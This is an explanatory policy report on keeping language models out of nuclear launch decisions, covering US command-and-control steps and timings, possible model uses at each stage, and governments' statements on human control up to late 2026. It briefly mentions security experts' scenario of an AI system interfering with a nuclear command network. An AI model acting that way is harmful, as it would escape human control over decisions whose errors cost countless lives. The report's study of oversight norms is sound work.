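# Norms keeping language models out of decisions to use nuclear weapons

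## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and where a language model could enter it

Most governments that have nuclear weapons have said that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide whether to use them. In the best-known statement, from November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). But a president would base that decision on warnings, assessments and advice already produced by other people and many machines, and it is not obvious that the statement covers any of that work. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are good at reading, summarising and advising, so they are more likely to be used in this earlier work than at the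 moment of launch. What these governments have committed to, and whether keeping language models out would make nuclear war less likely, both depend a good deal on how a leader reaches the decision.

### From sensor to launch in the United States

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures and equipment that the United States uses to warn of an attack, support the president's decision on using nuclear weapons and carry orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

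Much of the work behind a decision to use nuclear weapons happens long before any crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority, describes how the president first issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is a set of ready-made strike options. Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, update these options when, for instance, Russia builds or dismantles missile silos.

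Satellites should be the first to detect an attack, because their infrared sensors pick up the heat of large rocket engines almost as soon as a missile leaves the ground. Ground stations process the data and send it to STRATCOM, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning organisation.

The next step is attack assessment, which means judging whether the event is an attack, who launched it, how large it is and what it is aimed at. Warning teams report the launch to their commanders and say how confident they are, which matters because false alarms have happened. The system compares data from two sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar, before producing its best assessment. Ground radars can detect a long-range missile in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch. Knight-Boyle points out that a president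 under time pressure may decide before the radars have added any information.

Meanwhile, officers set up an emergency conference call. Advisers normally try to confirm the warning before more senior officials join and, if necessary, the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably bring in the president at once. The STRATCOM commander would likely present the options. Once the president wants to discuss a strike, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference.

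The prepared options are in the "black book", inside a briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Jimmy Carter found the original too dense to use quickly, and one former aide compared the simplified version to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also do nothing, or ask STRATCOM for an option that is not in the book. STRATCOM can plan a small new strike fairly fast, but in a crisis it could not plan one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers still have to review the plan.

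According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

The remaining steps are close to mechanical. The president proves his identity with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step takes about a minute. Launch crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with the codes in the message. In the missile fields, five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews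 can launch them, so a launch could go ahead even if three crews refused. Land-based missiles could fire two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines would need about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

### The minutes available

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire before the attack lands, every step must be finished within the flight time. If the flight lasts fifteen minutes, sending the order takes one minute and the land-based crews need two to carry it out, which leaves twelve for detection, assessment, the conference and the president's decision. Some analysts therefore estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information,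 review the options and decide.

That deadline applies only to a president who wants to launch on warning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the present arrangement reply that the United States has forces that could survive an attack and that nothing obliges the president to launch promptly. A president might also consider using nuclear weapons when no missile is incoming, such as during a regional war that had gone badly. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders could then have days or weeks. In ten minutes nobody can check much, so a wrong sentence in a language model's summary could do a lot of damage. Over two weeks staff would have time to check, but they could also consult the model hundreds of times, and its output could spread through the paperwork.

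It is hard to say how far this sequence applies to other countries, because the official statements from Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France that the Arms Control Association collects cover who holds control, but not steps or timings. Russia places strict oversight with its "highest military and political leadership", which suggests that the president does not act alone, though oversight need not include authority to launch. China wants relevant weapons systems under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Britain promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out such use. Britain carries all its own warheads on submarines, which an attacker would struggle to destroy, so a prime minister has less reason to hurry. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France treats control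 over its weapons and the decision to use them under one heading, and cites a commitment to human control that it made with Britain and the United States in 2022.

### What sets a language model apart

Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then training it further to follow instructions. It accepts almost any request in words and produces text or, when developers connect it to other software, actions. In rule-based automation, by contrast, a programmer writes each instruction (if two sensors report a launch within so many seconds, sound the alarm), so an engineer can read the rules and work out what the system will do with a given input. A narrow classifier learns from labelled examples, such as infrared images marked "missile" or "not missile", and gives each new image a label and a score. Nobody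 wrote its rules, but it has only a few possible outputs, so testers can run it on thousands of cases and count the errors. A language model can produce open-ended output. Unlike an image classifier, it can compare a satellite report with a foreign minister's speech and describe how they fit together, but it can also write a fluent paragraph that is wrong in a way no tester thought to look for.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argues that both types of learned system can affect a nuclear decision indirectly. His examples are the computer vision models in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017, and the language models that staff use to scope problems and analyse missions.

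### Possible uses, stage by stage

The tasks in the table are ones the technology could do. None of them is a known deployment.

| Stage | What a language model could do | Who would use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Little, since classifiers and signal processing suit raw sensor data better; it could describe the event in plain words | Warning teams |
| Attack assessment | Fuse sensor reports with intelligence, translate intercepted messages, check whether a launch matches an announced test | Commanders at NORAD and STRATCOM |
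| Conference | Summarise the situation, translate a message from the adversary, forecast the adversary's next move | The president and advisers |
| Options | Draft a new strike option, compare it with presidential guidance, prepare the legal review | Planners and lawyers, then the president |
| Choice | Answer the president's questions or recommend an option | The president |
| Authentication | Nothing useful; a fixed rule compares codes better | The command centre |
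| Transmission | Write the order in the required format | The command centre and the crews |
| Execution | Nothing useful while crews compare codes and turn keys | The crews |

Nearly all the tasks that naturally suit a language model come before the leader decides. After the decision, the system has to be exact, and a language model is unsuitable because it might phrase the same order in two different ways.

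The table also omits the most indirect way a model could influence the decision. Suppose an analyst at a regional command, with no nuclear duties, asks a language model to summarise a month of troop movements. A colleague relies on the summary in an assessment of the adversary's intentions, and a line from that assessment ends up in the president's briefing. Nobody on the call knows that a model was involved. Shanahan thinks this kind of influence is more immediate than people assume, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

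### What is publicly known of present use

General Anthony Cotton discussed AI as STRATCOM's commander in an October 2024 speech, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024). He said STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled "human-led decision support tools" for complex and urgent situations, and that AI would improve decisions but must never make them. He also asked for research into the risks of AI's "indirect integration" into nuclear decision-making, a concern close to Shanahan's.

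A month later, at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Cotton was more specific about where AI could save time: planning, intelligence products and the status of his forces (transcript of *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3*, 2024). If a president asked for something new, he wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He insisted that no machine would present forces to the president, but AI would still help prepare the options just before the president chooses.

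By March 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was describing AI as already in use. He called AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" in analysing and interpreting large streams of data, a remark quoted in Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). In June, Correll told DefenseScoop (2026) that his teams increasingly used AI to speed up planning for routing and asset management. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said AI could flag warning signs long before a human analyst would and could supply decision-support and wargaming tools, but he ruled out replacing people with AI in key decisions.

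These remarks don't establish that language models have a role in nuclear warning or launch systems. STRATCOM has work besides the nuclear arsenal, including global surveillance, so AI could be integral to its mission without being used in those systems. "AI and machine learning" also includes classifiers as well as language models.

The evidence on language models comes from the wider US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Its GenAI.mil platform offers staff commercial models, including Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified work. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from a military association and so a weaker source, predicts that programs announced in May 2026 will later be approved for classified networks. Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operations data,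 according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). STRATCOM is one of those commands, but this does not show that Maven's output reaches a nuclear conference.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect integration was almost certain. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* made the stronger claim that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Its examples, however, are conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and treats better AI processing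 and presentation of the data as a future possibility.

Other uses are only proposals. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, reports that a general suggested using AI to pick the fastest and most secure path for sending an order to the forces, and that a colonel suggested using it to predict maintenance needs. Neither job requires a language model. On present evidence, a language model is likely to be used somewhere upstream of a US nuclear decision, but its use inside the warning or launch systems is speculation.

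### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually add that a human will stay "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot take an action unless a person approves it. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself and the person can stop it. The Arms Control Association traces the stricter idea to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human operator must select and authorise the specific targets. If the person does nothing, because they are asleep, cut off or unsure, the action goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. That difference matters a great deal for a nuclear launch, so it is a little surprising that Trevithick summarises the officers he heard as wanting people "in or at least on the loop", even though one of them stressed that the president would always decide on nuclear use.

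Both terms suit systems that take action. A language model that summarises intelligence doesn't launch anything, and a president who orders a strike after reading a bad summary is still fully in the loop for that strike. The phrase "in the loop" once had a broader meaning in nuclear command. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, it described a person who verified and analysed what the command systems reported and dealt with technical faults, as well as making the launch decision. By that standard, an officer who passed a model's summary up the chain without reading it would not be in the loop.

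## What nuclear-armed governments have promised about human control

Nuclear-armed governments began to promise human control in response to AI in 2022. In January 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" ("employment" is the official word for use). It also wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability separately with Russia and China. The Arms Control Association has since collected statements from seven nuclear-armed states. These promises differ in scope, although people often treat them as one norm. Some governments promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also promised it over the work that leads up to the decision and carries it out.

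### The texts of 2022

The earliest statement in the collection is the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, in which the British government promised that there would always be "human political control of our nuclear weapons" and urged the other nuclear powers to promise the same. "Political" suggests control by government ministers, not just by officers. The promise covers the weapons in general, in peacetime as well as in a crisis, and has no separate clause on the decision to fire or on the information used to make it.

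Two months later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the treaty's members hold about every five years. The three governments committed to "maintain human control and involvement" for every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Warnings, assessments and briefings inform a president's decision, and the coded order and the work of the launch crews execute it, so the promise appears to cover stages both before and after the decision. But it applies only to "critical" actions, a term that still has no agreed definition.

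In October 2022 the Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The working paper did not mention decisions to end nuclear use. Including them is sensible, because a machine that could block or delay a ceasefire would be nearly as alarming as one that could launch weapons. The administration also replaced the working paper's "control and involvement" with "in the loop". An officer who is only "on the loop" is arguably still involved, so the Posture Review is probably stricter about how orders are executed.

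### The REAIM sentence of 2024

A larger group of governments endorsed the working paper's wording in 2024, at a summit in South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, has one passage on nuclear weapons. In it, the endorsing governments called human control and involvement "especially crucial" for actions that inform and execute decisions on nuclear use. The rest of the passage repeats the 2022 working paper word for word.

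Britain, France and the United States endorsed the Blueprint, but they had already made the promise. Pakistan's endorsement was more of a change. Pakistan is the only other nuclear-armed state that the Arms Control Association lists as having accepted the language on informing and executing. A journalist said at a White House briefing that November that China had not endorsed the Blueprint, and the American official who answered did not dispute it.

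### The Biden-Xi affirmation

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Donald Trump returned to office, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The United States and China had been making some progress on AI but very little on nuclear weapons. Their presidents agreed to work together on AI risk at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and officials held the countries' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (VOV World, 2024). In July 2024, however, China ended bilateral talks on reducing nuclear risk, citing US arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

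Little is public about how the two sides negotiated the sentence. The fullest account comes from the White House transcript of a question session that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held with journalists after the meeting. One journalist assumed that officials had settled the wording in advance and asked whether China's position had changed. Sullivan replied that the two sides had no such agreement at Woodside and had one now, and left the press "to fill in the gaps". When the same journalist asked how China had come to agree after refusing the Seoul text, Sullivan said that only Beijing could explain its decisions.

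The difference in wording may explain why China agreed to the Lima sentence but did not endorse the Blueprint. The Blueprint calls for human control over informing and executing the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. This is a guess, because the Blueprint is about military AI in general and China could have objected to another part of it.

Sullivan described the agreement modestly, as a basic principle to build on. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He classed the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. When a journalist asked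 whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had received no assurances.

If Sullivan was right that nobody intended to automate the decision, the affirmation did not change either country's plans, so its value would have to lie in reassurance and precedent. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the affirmation eased the worry that major nuclear powers might consider automating launch decisions and, perhaps more importantly, showed that these powers could agree on something in this area.

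### How the American and Chinese summaries compare

The governments published separate official summaries of the meeting, and China issued two. All three put the nuclear sentence in the passage on AI. Its wording is nearly identical in English, apart from "stressed" for "affirmed" in the first Chinese version, but the surrounding sentences differ.

In the White House summary, the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed the need for care in developing AI for military purposes. China's main summary, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), omits these points and mentions international cooperation and AI for good immediately before the nuclear sentence. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted its spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the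 Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes the points on risk, safety and military AI in terms close to the American ones. Anyone who compares only the two main summaries will therefore overstate the disagreement.

None of the three versions of the nuclear sentence mentions AI. Read literally, the sentence would also rule out a simple automatic launch system with no machine learning. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, made the contrast with AI explicit in the phrase "human control, instead of AI". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the White House summary largely mirrored the one from Woodside, with the nuclear sentence as the notable exception.

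### Statements since Lima

Several governments set out their positions in reply to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain. The Arms Control Association dates Russia's reply to December 2024 and quotes it in an unofficial translation. In it, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But Russia also said states could exercise control in several ways, and it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

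Pakistan used the same phrase in its reply. It noted that some states had committed themselves to "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supported the principle, and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, often called the P5. If Pakistan meant the term in that sense, it was supporting the principle and asking others to adopt it, but not quite making a promise about its own arsenal. Pakistan made a firmer commitment when it endorsed the REAIM Blueprint.

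China addressed the subject again in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The paper called for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". That purpose suggests a worry about weapons that act without orders. The passage doesn't obviously cover a leader who gives a properly authorised order after reading a bad machine-written assessment.

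India's statement is the shortest. In February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" makes this broader than the Lima sentence, since a government also decides when to raise the alert level or move warheads. But it doesn't cover the information behind those decisions.

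Three of the P5 addressed human control in their national reports to the 2026 NPT review conference:

- The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. Sullivan had no assurances about Trump, but in the event the Trump administration kept the substance of the 2022 Posture Review. It did drop the words "all actions critical to". Without "critical", the promise could cover more of the work. Without "all actions", one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it.
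- Russia stated, again in an unofficial translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". A decisive role for people is compatible with a large role for machines, and Russia did not say which tasks it had in mind.
- France made no new promise and referred back to the working paper of August 2022.

### Washington and Beijing after Lima

Chatham House suggested in May 2026, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, that the two presidents reaffirm the Lima commitment and perhaps go further. Nothing in Davenport's account of the summit indicates that they did. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. Both governments announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability",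 but Davenport reads that phrase, which came from the Chinese side, as covering politics and economics as much as the military balance. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to implement or enforce human control.

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, American and Chinese security experts, whose dialogue helps inform official talks, asked both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. Leaders might then have only minutes to work out whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

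At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI incident channel might help in the experts' scenario, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

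China's summary of the September meeting contains the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks this echoes Lima, but the similarity is weak because the sentence is about AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. Lonergan also stresses that the new arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so may make accidental escalation less likely.

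The terms of the latest exchange, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, are less clear. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An agreement on those terms would cover a nuclear strike, which is plainly a major military operation, and a great deal of conventional warfare that the Lima sentence leaves out. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since someone who only monitors an automated process is involved in it.

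The Chinese account does not confirm the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it mentions no joint commitment on military or nuclear decisions. Until one government publishes a text, Bessent's remarks are evidence that the presidents discussed the subject, but rather weak evidence of what they agreed. It is unclear whether officials have held the next round of the AI dialogue, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

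Nearly all the follow-up has concerned AI in general. The Lima sentence remains the only joint statement the United States and China have published on human control of nuclear decisions.

### Israel, North Korea and the P5

The Arms Control Association's collection has no entry for Israel or North Korea, though either may have spoken on the subject elsewhere. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about who would decide to use them. North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. The same law calls for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system, but it does not make clear whether a person or a machine would launch the strike.

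The P5 also appear to have issued no joint statement on AI. China and Russia did not co-author the August 2022 working paper that people often mistake for one. All five governments did issue a joint statement in January of the same year, which may add to the confusion. It said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but it does not mention AI. Each of the five has since endorsed human control in some form, and the Arms Control Association calls what they share a "broad but loose consensus".

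### Legal force and a comparison

These texts are political commitments, and none is legally binding. A government could drop its promise from its next strategy or national report without breaking a treaty. Public statements can occasionally bind a state. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, because the court found that France had intended to bind itself. Such an intention would be difficult to show in a meeting summary or defence strategy. Congress has put a version of the principle into US law, but other countries cannot enforce that law.

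The table sorts the promises by what their wording covers. Some governments appear more than once because they have used different wording on different occasions. China, Russia and India have not joined any of the listed texts that extend to informing and executing the decision.

| What the wording covers | Who promised | Text | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision alone | United States and China | Biden-Xi affirmation, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
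| The decision alone | Pakistan (as a principle it supports) | Reply to UN resolution 79/239 | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| The decision alone | India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| The decision and what informs and executes it | United States, United Kingdom, France | NPT working paper, August 2022 | "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
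| The decision and what informs and executes it | United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" |
| The decision and what informs and executes it | United States, United Kingdom, France, Pakistan and others | REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Same formula as the working paper |
| The decision and what informs and executes it | United States | NPT national report, 2026 | "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
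| The decision and what informs and executes it | France | NPT national report, 2026 | Refers back to the working paper |
| Weapons in general | United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" |
| Weapons in general | Russia | Reply to UN resolution 79/239 | "an important constraint" |
| Weapons in general | China | White paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" |
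| Weapons in general | Russia | NPT national report, 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

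## Why the promise has not become a common text at the UN

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have endorsed human control in some form, but they have not agreed on a joint text at the United Nations. In late 2025 France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control, and in May 2026 a passage on the subject was dropped from the draft final document of the NPT review conference. Most of these governments restated their own commitments at about the same time.

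### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December, following consultations that Mexico began in July. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. It "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies with commitments that NC3 systems using AI will stay under human control and will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. It also asks these states to tell other governments, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they carry out the policies. In the remaining paragraphs, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on its provisional agenda for autumn 2026.

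The resolution uses the strong word "demands" but is not legally binding. It also does not ban AI from NC3, since its request for national policies presupposes that some NC3 systems will use AI. The drafters also borrowed from the nuclear-armed states' own promises, taking note in the preamble of the Biden-Xi affirmation and the wider British and French commitment.

None of this persuaded any nuclear-armed state to vote for the resolution, which the General Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the votes against came from France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

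These votes don't show that anyone rejected human control itself. Delegations can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, and *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists separate votes on the preamble paragraph about AI's technical failings and on the decision to put the subject on the next year's agenda, but none on the demand for human control.

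### What the governments said

Most of the explanations come from the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

The day before that vote, Russia argued that the nuclear uses of AI belonged in a broader discussion of strategic stability, held mainly among nuclear-armed states (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). It also called the initiative premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control. Without shared definitions, Russia argued, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

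The three Western governments gave a much shorter reason. In the *Explanation of vote* (2025) that France delivered for all three, they objected that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. In the next sentence they repeated the promise of human control from their 2022 working paper. They did not claim that the resolution conflicted with that promise.

In an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. But Russia and the three Western states gave different reasons, so it is unclear which of them China shared. A remark China made about another resolution may be a better clue. It argued that states should adopt nuclear transparency measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions, so it may have disliked being urged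 to publish a policy on its command systems. This is an inference, however, and China published a white paper with a line on human control a few weeks later.

According to RSIS, Pakistan complained that the resolution dealt only with NC3 and so missed other risks involving AI and nuclear weapons, and that it ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their NC3 and how much they disclose about it. The first complaint is unusual because it implies that the resolution was too narrow. Pakistan still acknowledged the danger, warning in a general statement that year that AI without guardrails could speed up decisions beyond human control.

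Of the three that abstained, India explained its vote most fully. It told the committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). But it also thought that governments did not yet agree on the key concepts, that AI might improve NC3, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that explained their votes on the draft.

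Egypt voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

### The NPT drafts of 2026

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 offered another chance to agree on a common text. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority even if every nuclear-armed state objects, but a review conference seeks consensus on its final document, so even one objector can keep a sentence out.

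The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included a reference to human control over nuclear weapons in the initial draft. The idea had wide support at first. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Cambodia stressed that no government could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

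By the second revision, the draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. Viet circulated the third revision on 21 May, a day before the conference ended, without that passage. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), it contained only a general reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", in a list of possible topics for risk reduction.

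Sethi and Samudra attribute the deletion to Russia, which had objected that the reference was unnecessary. In its report to the same conference, Russia gave human judgment a "decisive role" in the nuclear field, so it may have meant that the point was already obvious. Or it may not have wanted the point in an agreed document.

Russia's objection probably wasn't the only reason the sentence was dropped. Viet cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 between the second and third revisions, and he removed or softened many passages unrelated to AI. He deleted the mention of New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and replaced a call for the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war with a request that they "explore voluntary measures". As president, he was trying to save a consensus on the last full day, which gave him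 good reason to drop a sentence that a nuclear power had called unnecessary.

Dropping the human-control passage did not bring agreement. Viet produced a fourth revision on 22 May, still without the passage, but never put it forward for adoption. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to a disputed paragraph about Iran's nuclear activities. Sethi and Samudra think the causes went deeper, but they don't suggest that AI was one of them. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and the next is due in 2031.

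### The prohibition treaty conference and the autumn of 2026

The most recent call for human control came from states without nuclear weapons. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, held their first review conference in New York in late 2026. On 4 December, the 75 members called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control, and warned of the risks of building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command systems. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

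Speakers at a forum held before the conference had warned more specifically that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

Such a call might still put some pressure on governments that stay away. Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told journalists that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers. But her examples were a new British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Both concern identifiable people with a claim against the government, and so far there is no such group for AI in nuclear command.

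Resolution 80/23 had placed the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for autumn 2026, but that didn't oblige anyone to propose a new text. It is unclear whether the First Committee adopted one that autumn, or whether the P5 discussed AI in their own consultations.

### Which explanation fits

Russia's objection to the forum looks sincere, or at least habitual. At the same meeting in October 2025, it opposed a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, again because it thought the work was starting too early. It had argued against phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements before Mexico's draft existed. But Russia wants the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves, and there is little sign that it has pressed them to do so, which makes its objection less convincing. If the P5 took up the subject and Russia still refused a sentence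 on human control, its objection to the forum would look like an excuse.

The same explanation does not fit France and Britain well. Both accept texts on nuclear weapons in the First Committee when they like the contents. France supported the group of experts that Russia opposed, and Britain backed a resolution on the nuclear test ban. Neither voted against or abstained on a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5 on the same day as 80/23.

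The United States voted against that broader resolution, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it feared a first step towards a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over AI. The Trump administration may have had the same worry about the nuclear text, though the joint statement with France and Britain doesn't mention it.

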